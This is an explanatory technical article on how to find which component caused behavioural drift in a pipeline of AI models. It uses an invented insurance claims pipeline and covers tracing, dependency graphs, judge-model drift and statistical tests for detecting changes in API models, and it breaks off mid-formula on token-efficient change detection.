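# Locating the source of behavioural drift in pipelines of AI models

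## What it means to locate drift in a pipeline of models

Many AI products answer a request with a pipeline of models, in which the output of one model becomes part of the input of another. For example, one model extracts material, another condenses it, and a third writes the reply or makes the decision. A pipeline's components are the parts that an engineer could replace separately: a model with its prompt and settings, a retriever that looks up documents, a tool such as a database, or a judge, which is a language model that scores the outputs of other models. Information flows from upstream components to downstream ones. When the final output gets worse over time, locating the drift means finding the component that changed, which may be several steps upstream of where the errors become visible.

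The difficulty of locating a fault in a pipeline predates chatbots. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) studied an image-captioning system with three learned components, for visual detection, language generation and caption ranking, and had crowdworkers repair the output of individual components. The repairs differed widely in effectiveness (18%, 3% and 27%), partly because the components were entangled and errors propagated irregularly. Improving one component could make the whole system worse. Pipelines of language models have the same problem. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), which describes eight agents working in sequence, acknowledges that no measure of what the user receives can be attributed to a particular agent, because each agent consumes the output of the one before.

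### An insurance example

In this invented example, an insurer handles claims with three models. An extractor pulls the relevant policy clauses from the claim file, a summariser condenses them into a paragraph, and a decider approves or refuses the claim based on that paragraph. Some policies contain an exclusion clause, which lists what the insurance does not cover, such as flood damage. In March, a judge model that reviews the decisions finds 14 wrong approvals per 100 claims with an exclusion clause. In June, it finds 26.

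The provider of any of the three models may have changed it, or the insurer's staff may have edited a prompt, a setting or a store of documents that one of the models uses. Although the decider issues the approvals, it may be working exactly as before on summaries that have become worse. June's claims may differ from earlier ones. The judge may also have changed, in which case the decisions could be as good as before.

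### Drift and inherited change

People use "drift" loosely. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a taxonomy of measurement failures in AI systems, uses "model drift" for a provider's unannounced update, a shift in what users send, and the loss of quality that comes with very long prompts. These problems need different fixes, so a narrower definition is more useful. Here, drift means a change over time in a component's mechanism, which is the conditional distribution of its output given its input, P(output | input). This distribution gives the probability of each possible output for each possible input.

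The definition uses a distribution because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question are not evidence of drift. "Input" covers everything that reaches the component during a request, including retrieved documents and earlier conversation. The standing prompt and the settings are part of the component, so editing either can cause drift even when the model's weights (the numbers set by training) are unchanged.

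Someone who watches a component in operation sees only its outputs, and these depend on two things:

P(output) = Σ P(output | input) × P(input), summed over all inputs.

An inherited change is a change in outputs that occurs because P(input) has changed while the mechanism has not. Suppose the decider wrongly approves 10% of claims when the summary mentions the exclusion and 90% when the summary omits it. In March the extractor misses the exclusion in 5% of these claims, and the summariser faithfully condenses whatever it receives. The rate of wrong approvals is then 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14. By June the extractor misses 20%, and the rate is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.26. The decider's two conditional rates are the same in both months, so restoring its March version would not reduce the wrong approvals.

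Other causes could produce the same rise in the total from 14% to 26%. If the extractor had stayed at 5% and the decider's error rate on complete summaries had risen from 10% to about 23%, the total would again be 26%. It is also possible that no model changed. If the extractor misses the exclusion in a quarter of long policies and never in short ones, a rise in the share of long policies from 20% to 80% also raises its miss rate from 5% to 20%. Or the judge may have changed, with the new version marking as wrong, in every 100 claims, 12 approvals that the old version would have accepted. Drift can also leave the total unchanged. If the extractor stopped missing exclusions and the decider's error rate on complete summaries rose to 14%, the total would stay at 14% even though two components had changed.

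Experiments with real models also show inherited change. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) studied conversations in which model A writes the early turns and model B finishes. It compared B's score with its score when it writes every turn, and fitted the difference as μ + α<sub>A</sub> + β<sub>B</sub>, where μ is the average effect, α<sub>A</sub> is A's influence, and β<sub>B</sub> is B's susceptibility. The early turns sometimes helped B and sometimes harmed it. The sum did not fit every pair, so the damage from poor early turns depends partly on which model receives them.

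### Where changes come from

A model rented through an API (the interface by which one program calls another) can change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model itself, such as new weights, from changes to the system around it, such as the provider's own prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval or routing between models. It also lists differences between a provider's chatbot and its API. All nine providers in its sample offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. The name deepseek-chat stayed available from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls it "version drift" when the provider changes only how a model is delivered and "product drift" when it replaces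 or removes the model. For the insurer, both count as drift if the responses to the same inputs change.

It is uncertain how often model endpoints change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found 37 suspected changes in over four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Anthropic's Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and suggests a silent change of infrastructure as the cause. Random sampling could explain a single result like this just as well.

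The cause can also lie in the product that surrounds the model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that the model had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, none of which affected the API. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug caused the feature to clear reasoning at every later turn. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) that limited the length of replies, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

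The caching bug is hard to classify under this definition. It removed text before the text reached the model, so the model inherited a change. If the component is the whole product, the same event is drift. Engineers have to set the boundaries before they can say which component changed. The sensible place for a boundary is wherever they can swap one part for another.

Editing a prompt can affect later steps in a pipeline, just as replacing a model can. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose developers replaced a structured instruction with a free-form one. Quality dropped at the step that fills in the details for an account lookup, which lowered quality at later steps too. The developers fixed the problem within hours by restoring the old wording.

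The judge is as plausible a source of drift as the models it scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three open-weight models scored the same frozen set of research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Mistral-Small gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. An insurer whose judge changed like this would see its measured error rate move for reasons unrelated to the claims.

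*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates drift in the product from drift in the judge by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. The product cannot alter these items, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. In a test with a real change of judge version, the method identified the judge in all 60 runs. When the product and judge alarms go off close together, the method by design attributes the drift to the judge, so a real decline in the product that coincides with a judge update stays undiagnosed for the time being.

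Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply a similar sorting to a customer-service agent in a food-delivery business. They attribute each confirmed failure to the model, the prompt or written procedure, the tools and surrounding software, the judge, or the infrastructure (a timeout, for example). To attribute a failure to the model, they look for an error that recurs with the same context and working tools. They do not attribute a failure to a procedure just because it was edited at the time, since "co-occurrence is not causation". Where they can, they rerun the case, varying one factor at a time. Where they cannot isolate the cause, they record several causes or none. Their list has no entry for a change in what customers ask, which makes sense for sorting individual failures because such a change is visible only across many requests.

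### Decay within a session

Some authors use "drift" for a change within one long session. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) uses the term for a progressive decline in agents' behaviour over many interactions, with no change to their weights. Rath suggests that the conversation fills with stale material and that an agent's outputs return as its later inputs, so small errors compound. The paper reports a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%, but all 847 workflows behind its results are simulated, and Rath also set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. The figures therefore show what would follow from Rath's assumptions, not how any deployed system behaves.

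Under the definition used here, such a decline is not drift, because the mechanism stays the same while the input grows. A new session should restore the earlier behaviour, whereas a changed model version can respond differently from the first message. The symptoms alone may not show which of the two has happened. Claude Code's caching bug made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive late in a session, much as Rath describes, but a software release on a known date had introduced the bug.

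### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Checking whether a system's behaviour has changed over time should include finding the date of the change. Identifying which component changed then requires comparing each component's mechanism before and after that date. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) already distinguished these tasks as detection and diagnosis.

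Failure attribution identifies which step ruined a single run, and it applies even to a system that has never changed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as predicting e, the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, given a transcript H = (h<sub>1</sub>, …, h<sub>n</sub>) of the agents' outputs in order. A stricter version is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Even human experts need some latitude in making this judgement. The annotation guidelines in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) require a single responsible agent, chosen by the most serious mistake if several agents erred, but "allow for some subjectivity".

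The insurance figures show how far the answers can differ. If only the extractor changed, 100 claims in June produce 18 wrong approvals after a missed exclusion and 8 after a complete summary. An engineer who opens one of those 8 runs will correctly conclude that the decider made the decisive error. But the decider already made 9.5 such errors per 100 claims in March, and it has not changed since. The evidence that the extractor changed is the rise in wrong approvals after a missed exclusion, from 4.5 to 18, but that rise would look the same if the policies had just become longer.

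### What microservice engineers already do

Software engineers have long faced a similar problem. Large cloud applications now mostly consist of microservices, which are small programs that each do one job, such as payment or shipping. Teams can develop and deploy these services independently, and the services call one another over a network. This design makes applications easier to extend, but Pham (2026) notes in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* that a failure in one service can quickly spread to others.

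Engineers monitor a running system through telemetry, the data it records about itself. Metrics are numbers sampled at intervals, such as processor load, response time or the share of requests that fail. Logs are messages that programs write as they work. Many systems also record events: who did what to which resource, and when. In one of Pham's examples, somebody deletes a security group (a set of network access rules), and a later attempt to attach a network fails as a result. In a pipeline of models, the natural counterpart would be an edit to a prompt.

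A trace records one request's path through the system. It consists of spans, each of which records a single operation's start and end times, service and status. Common identifiers link the spans so that an engineer can see which operation called which. Pham shows the trace of a customer's delayed order in an online shop. The delay is visible at the front end, but an engineer can follow the spans back through the chain of calls to the payment service, where it began. However, programmers usually have to modify the services' source code to produce traces.

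Root-cause analysis (RCA) uses telemetry to rank a system's components by how likely each is to be the origin of a fault. Engineers distinguish the fault (say, a memory leak) from the failure (a service's inability to do its job) and the anomalies (the symptoms they can observe). RCA can identify the faulty service or, at a finer level, the particular metric or log entry that indicates the fault. Some algorithms use a known map of calls between services, and others infer a causal graph from the metrics.

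These methods look transferable because an insurer's pipeline and an online shop both have many linked parts, symptoms that surface far from their cause, and, if someone has set up logging, a record of each request. A claim would produce a trace with three spans, one for each model. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, make this comparison explicitly and adapt tracing to a rail-inspection system made of several neural networks. They argue that end-to-end tests cannot identify which component is at fault, while tests of isolated components miss the faults that arise between them. They also warn against assuming that the first component to fail a check is the source, because a subtle error further upstream may have passed an incomplete check. This warning matters more for the insurer than for the shop, because the span of a slow payment service records the delay, whereas an extractor that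 drops an exclusion clause can return fluent, well-formed text on time and without an error code.

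## Recording the runs and drawing the dependency graph

A dropped clause produces no error code, so the evidence has to come from the text that passes between the models. To compare a component's mechanism in March with its mechanism in June, the insurer needs inputs and outputs from both months. Nobody can reliably reconstruct March's inputs in June, so recording has to start before anything goes wrong. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the stored inputs and outputs may be the only evidence of how it behaved.

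### What to store for each step

Each span should contain:

- the full input, exactly as the model received it, after the program has filled in the prompt template and cut anything too long
- the full output
- the version of the prompt
- the model name in the request, and the model name that the provider returned
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is
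- the retrieved documents, with their revision numbers
- the results of any tool calls
- the parent span, meaning the operation that called this one

The table below shows an invented trace of one wrongly approved claim in June. The claim is for a flooded kitchen, and clause 6.2 of the policy excludes flood damage. A small program, the orchestrator (span s0), calls the three models in turn. The retriever and the claims database have no spans of their own, which keeps the table short.

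| Field | Extractor | Summariser | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span and parent | s1, parent s0 | s2, parent s0 | s3, parent s0 |
| Full input | instructions, claim file, policy P-88 | instructions, clauses 2.1 and 4.3 | instructions, summary, claims history |
| Output | clauses 2.1 and 4.3 | "The policy covers water damage to fitted kitchens." | approve |
| Prompt version | extract-7 | condense-3 | decide-12 |
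| Model requested | model-a | model-b | model-c |
| Model returned | model-a, dated May 19 | model-b, dated January 8 | none |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Retrieved documents | P-88, revision 5, with clause 6.2 | none | none |
| Tool results | none | none | no earlier claims |

The extractor received clause 6.2 but left it out, so the decider never received the exclusion. In March, the decider already approved 90% of such claims. If the insurer had stored only the outputs, the same trace could also have come from a retriever that fetched an old revision of the policy or a program that cut the policy off before clause 6.2.

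The extractor also missed some exclusions in March, so this trace does not show that it has changed. To find out, the insurer has to calculate the extractor's miss rate for each month across all stored runs whose input contained an exclusion clause. With full inputs, the insurer can also calculate this rate separately for long and short policies, which shows whether the rise came only from a change in the mix of policies. The insurer needs the same kind of record for the judge.

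### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. Its semantic conventions set the names and meanings of fields, so different monitoring tools can interpret the same trace. The conventions for generative AI are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article published by the AI-gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. They still had the status "Development", and the repository had no official release as of August 21.

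The conventions define spans for model calls, retrieval, memory operations and tool use, and for planning steps and whole workflows in agent systems. However, these spans appear only if the framework or the team's own code produces them. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) acknowledges that adding this code to each new framework takes substantial engineering time. It describes a trial in which AI agents write the code and engineers review it.

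Much of what the insurer needs is optional. In the version published before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation and the provider for every model call. It also requires the name of the requested model if available. It recommends recording the temperature and similar settings, and the name of the model that answered, if available. Recording any text is opt-in, including instructions, inputs, outputs, retrieved documents and tool results. With the default settings, the insurer could see how long the extractor took and how many tokens (word fragments) it processed, but not which clauses it returned.

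This default is reasonable because prompts are often large and may contain private information, such as a claimant's medical history. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry also lets teams filter or truncate the text, which is risky here because the part removed might be the exclusion clause. Recording a hash, a short code calculated from the full text, would at least show whether two inputs were identical.

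Even a team that opts in to everything will have gaps in its records. The minimum record of a retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score, so if someone edits the document and keeps its identifier, the record looks the same. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for a prompt's name, an agent's version, and an evaluator's score and explanation, but none for the version of the prompt or the evaluator. The insurer would have to add custom fields for these. It should also record which version of the conventions each library follows, because existing libraries keep their old field names by default and an upgrade could rename fields between March and June.

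### Why a call tree is not a map of information flow

The parent identifiers link the spans of a trace into a tree. *LLMRCA*, by Tan, He and colleagues, describes the tree's nodes as services and its edges as calls, and adds model-specific context because conventional traces are too coarse. When an online shop slows down, the delay often spreads along the edges of this tree, because a service that waits for a slow one becomes slow too.

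Text can take a different route. In the insurer's trace, the orchestrator called all three models, so they appear as siblings:

```
Call tree                 Information flow

orchestrator              claim file and policy
├── extractor                   ↓
├── summariser              extractor → summariser → decider
└── decider
```

The tree has no edge from the extractor to the summariser, although most of the summariser's input is the extractor's output. An engineer could connect the two through the orchestrator, but the tree connects any two siblings this way, so every earlier call would look like a possible cause of drift in every later one. Timestamps have the same weakness, because they show that the extractor ran before the decider but not whether the decider received the extracted clauses directly, only the summary, or neither. If it receives the clauses directly, a change in the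 extractor can affect the decision without passing through the summariser.

Other links do not appear in the tree. If the models share a memory, a note that the extractor writes during one claim can influence how the decider handles another claim a week later, which creates a link between two traces. A cache can also hide a link. If the orchestrator reuses a stored summary when the same policy comes up again, a June trace will have no summariser span, though the text may come from the March version of the model. Bad summaries can also stay in the cache after the insurer has restored the old version. Retrieval stores can reverse the apparent direction of flow. If the insurer saves finished summaries in a store that the extractor searches, the summariser is upstream of the extractor for later claims.

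Loops cause a different problem. The decider might send a claim back to the extractor to ask for a missing page, so that each of the two affects the other. Many root-cause methods assume an acyclic graph, in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Engineers can remove the loop by giving every call its own node:

extractor, call 1 → decider, call 1 → extractor, call 2 → decider, call 2

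Each arrow now points forward in time, so the graph has no cycle. But both extractor calls use the same mechanism, so drift in it would affect both. A method that searches for one faulty node could split the evidence between the two calls, so the engineer has to group the nodes by component before ranking the possible sources of drift.

### Adding the missing arrows

A dependency graph for a pipeline of models needs an arrow from each producer of text to each consumer. One way to build it is as follows:

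1. Give every piece of text an identifier when a component produces it. This applies to model outputs, retrieved passages, tool results and memory entries.
2. Make the code that assembles each prompt record the identifiers of the pieces it includes, and whether it shortened any of them.
3. Draw an arrow from the span that produced each piece to the span that received it. In the example, this gives s1 → s2 → s3.
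4. Treat each entry in a memory, cache or retrieval store as a node. Draw an arrow from the span that wrote it to the entry, and from the entry to every span that read it, including spans in other traces.
5. Give repeated calls separate nodes.
6. Use a different kind of arrow where one component only determines whether another runs. An orchestrator that is itself a model might skip the summariser for short claims, which changes the decider's input even if the orchestrator adds no text to it.
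7. Merge the graphs from many runs into one graph of components, and count how often each arrow occurs.

For older runs without identifiers, a program can search each input for long passages that also occur in an earlier output. This finds copied text but misses paraphrases. If an orchestrating model rewrote the text before passing it on, the arrows in the graph should go through the orchestrator's span.

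The insurer can check the graph in a test environment by planting a made-up clause number in the extractor's output and searching all later inputs for it. If the number turns up in an input that no path of arrows from the extractor reaches, the graph is missing a link. The number's absence from an input doesn't show that the input is independent of the extractor, because a summariser may have left the number out.

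An arrow means only that the text was in the receiving model's input. The text may not have affected that model's output, and checking this requires re-running the pipeline with the text changed.

### How much complete records help

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing fields matter for diagnosing a failed run. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs out of 380 from three systems. Of these failures, 85 come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 91 come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Its planning and tool-use modules count as separate components.

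To collect the traces, the researchers placed a proxy between each system and its language model. The proxy logged every request and response, and tool results where it could observe them, without changes to the agents' code. An insurer could do the same, although a proxy would not capture reads and writes to a memory or cache inside the application. Each step in TraceElephant includes the acting agent's name, its complete input, its output and any tool logs. Metadata for the whole run covers the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. The published schema does not list the model name that the provider returned, an omission that matters more for finding drift than for explaining a single failed run.

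Three annotators, each with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems, labelled the component responsible for each failure and the step where it originated. They first worked independently, marking the cases they were unsure of, then discussed those cases until everyone agreed. Finally, each reviewed some of the others' labels. Chen and colleagues report first-round agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They do not say how many runs had more than one annotator in that round, so it is hard to tell how precise these figures are.

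The annotators looked for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Under this rule, a mistake does not count as the origin if a later component was supposed to catch it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice, the annotators blame the verifier, because the run could still have succeeded until then. Under the earlier definition, the decisive error would be the invented fact, since correcting it would also have made the run succeed.

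The rule makes sense for deciding where to repair a system, but it could mislead a team that is looking for drift. Suppose the insurer adds a checker that catches 60% of the exclusions the extractor misses. Out of every 100 claims with an exclusion, the extractor misses 5 in March and 20 in June, so 2 get past the checker in March and 8 in June. Annotators following the rule would blame the checker for all the resulting failures, and the number attributed to it would quadruple even though only the extractor had changed.

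Chen and colleagues then removed different parts of the record and asked language models to identify the responsible component and step. In one method, the model received the record all at once, and in the other, an agent looked up individual steps as needed. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Record available | Component, all at once | Step, all at once | Component, agent | Step, agent |
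|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Without metadata | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Without inputs | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Without either | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

With the complete record, the agent found the right step in 30% of runs, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. This is a gain of 13 percentage points; the paper's figure of 76% is the relative improvement. Removing the inputs reduced step-level accuracy more than removing the metadata did. Accuracy in identifying the component fell less, probably because an agent's role often indicates whether it is responsible.

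Even with everything available, the agent chose the wrong step in 70% of runs. The main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may well do better, and the differences between the rows are more informative than the accuracies themselves. The runs were also long, averaging 20.5 model calls for Captain-Agent and 29.3 for Magentic-One, so the insurer's three-step pipeline should be easier to diagnose. However, the figures in the table come from tests in which the diagnosing model also received the correct answer to the task or the results of software tests. An insurer often has no such answer for a live claim, and without this help the agent's step-level accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

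Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. Step-level accuracy was 8% when the responsible step was in the first third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third and 52% when it was in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may look harmless until a later step fails. The other two systems showed no such pattern. The Magentic-One result gives teams that suspect an upstream component a reason to examine early steps directly rather than rely on a model's reading of the whole trace.

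Replay, which also let the agent re-run the system from suspect steps with a changed input, helped only a little. The agent found the right step in 33.3% of runs instead of 30.3%, or about seven more of the 220. It found the right component in 66.7% of runs, up from 65.9%.

The researchers also re-examined Who&When, the earlier benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, whose traces mainly record agents' outputs. They judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its 184 failures from these outputs alone. In one case, they re-ran the original system to recover the missing inputs, which largely resolved the ambiguity. Better diagnostic models may not help much here, because the same outputs can result from an agent's own mistake or from bad information in its input.

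### What a provider can hide

Customers can't log information they never receive. The provider may return only the general model name that the customer requested, or no name at all, as with the decider in the example. OpenTelemetry warns that even the recorded provider may be wrong, because many hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format and may pass them to other companies' models.

Some services also return a system fingerprint, a code for tracking changes in the environment that runs the model, and the service tier that handled the request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* recommends storing the fingerprint and has a field for the tier. If the fingerprint changes, the insurer has a date to investigate but can't tell from the fingerprint what changed or whether the answers differ. An unchanged fingerprint is reassuring only if the provider updates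 it after every change that could affect the answers.

The model's internal steps are even harder to record. OpenTelemetry's list has a field for the number of reasoning tokens a model used, but Wang notes that agent spans do not expose the model's private reasoning. If the extractor's average fell from 900 reasoning tokens per claim in March to 300 in June, the insurer could suspect that the provider had lowered the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. But the insurer could not see which check the extractor had stopped making. The customer's trace also leaves out the provider's own prompts, safety classifiers and routing.

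For the insurer, all of these are a single component behind the API. It may be able to tell that the endpoint has drifted, but only the provider can find out which part changed. The insurer's evidence has to come from the endpoint's responses, ideally to the same inputs sent at regular intervals.

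## Testing whether a single model has changed

To test whether the extractor itself has drifted, the insurer can send it the same set of reference inputs in March and June and compare the answers. Because the inputs are fixed, a lasting difference in the answers has to come from the extractor's mechanism.

Each component needs its own set of test inputs. The extractor gets stored claim files, the summariser gets clauses that the extractor returned in March, and the decider gets March's summaries. The summariser's test doesn't use June's extractor, so drift in the extractor can't be mistaken for drift in the summariser. The insurer also has to replay the stored results of retrieval and tool calls, and clear any memory or cache before each request. Otherwise part of the input could change unnoticed. If somebody edited the extractor's prompt between March and June, a second run with the old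 prompt shows whether the edit or the endpoint is responsible.

### The judge comes first

A judge measured the rise from 14 to 26 wrong approvals per 100 claims, so the insurer should test the judge before the three models. A judge's reference inputs are stored decisions. March's judge has already scored the March decisions, so the insurer only has to give the same decisions to June's judge. The table shows how many wrong approvals per 100 claims June's judge would find under two explanations.

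| Decisions scored | March's judge | June's judge, if only the judge changed | June's judge, if only the decisions got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| March decisions | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| June decisions | not needed | 26 | 26 |

If the June judge scores the March decisions differently than the March judge did, the judge has changed. Scoring both the March and June decisions with the June judge then shows whether the decisions changed too.

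Editing the judge's prompt can reverse a result. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Yuchen Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight Gemini outputs with three versions of a judge prompt. The mean score out of 10 was 0 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. All eight outputs broke the required format under the first version, and none did under the other two. This is one extreme case with very few outputs, but the problem is easy to avoid by keeping the judge's version fixed and never pooling scores from different versions. On the insurer's monthly chart, the error rate should start a new line whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

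Rescoring can also miss a decline in quality. If June's judge gives nearly everything the same score, as the newer Mistral-Small did with research proposals, the March and June decisions will look alike even if June's are worse. Testing the judge on human-labelled decisions would reveal this problem.

### Comparing two sets of answers

The other components return text that can vary from one request to the next, so the insurer needs several answers to each reference input from each month, and a way to judge whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied one to model APIs. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), sets the similarity of answers within each sample against the similarity between the samples:

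MMD = E[k(m, m′)] + E[k(j, j′)] − 2 E[k(m, j)]

Here m and m′ are two March answers to the same input, j and j′ are two June answers, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple string kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(a, b) = Σ 1[a<sub>i</sub> = b<sub>i</sub>], summed over positions i, with the shorter answer padded to full length.

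If the model has not changed, a March answer resembles June answers as much as it resembles other March answers, and the MMD is close to zero. With several reference inputs, the test averages over them.

Suppose the extractor processes one claim file four times in March and four times in June, and each clause number counts as one token. In March it returns "2.1, 4.3, 6.2" three times and "2.1, 4.3" once. In June it returns "2.1, 4.3" all four times. Two identical answers match in 3 positions, including the padding, and two different answers match in 2.

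- Pairs of March answers: (3 × 3 + 3 × 2) / 6 = 2.5
- Pairs of June answers: 3
- Pairs with one answer from each month: (12 × 2 + 4 × 3) / 16 = 2.25
- MMD = 2.5 + 3 − 2 × 2.25 = 1

A permutation test shows whether 1 is a large value. If the model has not changed, the labels "March" and "June" are arbitrary, so the insurer can pool the eight answers, divide them into two groups of four in each of the 70 possible ways, and recalculate the MMD each time. In 10 of these divisions, the three answers with clause 6.2 fall into the same group and the MMD is 1. In the other 60 it is −0.17, which is possible because the estimate leaves out the comparison of each answer with itself. The p-value is the share of divisions with an MMD at least as large as the observed one, here 10/70 = 0.14. An unchanged extractor would produce such a result by chance one time in seven, which is too often to conclude that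 it changed. With eight answers per month in the same proportions, only 90 of 12,870 divisions would be as extreme, and the p-value would be 0.007. For larger samples, a program tries a few hundred random divisions instead of all of them.

The string kernel treats each position separately, so it can miss changes in how words are combined. Suppose half of the decider's March answers are "approve, covered" and half are "refuse, excluded", while half of its June answers are "approve, excluded" and half are "refuse, covered". Every June answer is self-contradictory, but the expected MMD is zero because each position has the same mix of words as in March.

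The kernel can also exaggerate a difference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tested a Mistral endpoint that left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. The string-kernel test flagged the endpoint in every trial before the researchers restored the space, and in 21% of trials afterwards.

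The insurer can avoid both problems by using a kernel that fits the task. If the kernel compares answers only by whether they list the exclusion clause, the MMD is the squared difference between the two months' miss rates. With rates of 5% and 20%, that is 0.15² = 0.0225. About 75 answers from each month would give the insurer an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level. But this test would not detect changes that left the miss rate the same.

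If nobody collected repeated answers in March, the insurer can still test for drift using ordinary logs. It can rerun a few hundred of March's logged inputs once each in June and count the claims where the two answers differ on the exclusion clause. Without drift, differences are equally likely in both directions. If 30 answers lost the clause and 10 gained it, the p-value is about 0.002. The insurer has to choose the claims without looking at March's answers, because claims chosen for their good answers in March would tend to have worse ones in June by chance alone.

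### What the string-kernel test found

Gao and colleagues first measured the test's power, meaning the share of real changes it detects. They used five open-weight models and 25 prompts, in which the model had to continue a short passage of Wikipedia. The altered versions included watermarked models, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern, and quantized ones, which store their weights with fewer bits. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% at the 5% significance level. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

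They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some deviations were large. For example, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These results don't show that any endpoint changed over time, since an endpoint could have deviated from its first day. To test for drift, the insurer would use the endpoint's own earlier answers as the reference instead of Meta's weights.

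### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

The string-kernel test needs hundreds of answers of up to 50 tokens each, which is affordable once a month but expensive once an hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a much cheaper test. The program sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log probabilities that the API returns for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. It averages each token's log probability over several requests in each period. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two periods:

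S = (1/n) Σ |ā<sub>i</sub><sup>(1)</sup> − ā<sub>i</sub><sup>(2)</sup>|, summed over the n tokens seen.

A permutation test again gives the p-value. The method is sensitive because a probability carries far more information than a sampled token. If a token's log probability falls from −0.70 to −0.75, its probability falls from 49.7% to 47.2%. Detecting that drop from sampled tokens alone would take thousands of answers.

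To compare methods on small changes, the same researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange, which contains 58 altered versions of each of five models. The alterations include fine-tuning (further training) on between 1 and 512 examples, removing some of the weights, and adding random noise to them. The benchmark scores each method by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overall, log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and the string-kernel test scored 0.670. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning or the removal of 0.1% of the weights, whereas the string-kernel test could detect removal only when half of the weights were missing. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the weights far less, was hard for every method to detect.

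The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, but not for those sent to its own API.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get almost the same sensitivity from output text alone. They look for border inputs, prompts for which the model's two likeliest first tokens are nearly tied. If d is the gap between the scores of these two tokens and T is the temperature, the model chooses the first over the second with probability

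1 / (1 + e<sup>−d/T</sup>).

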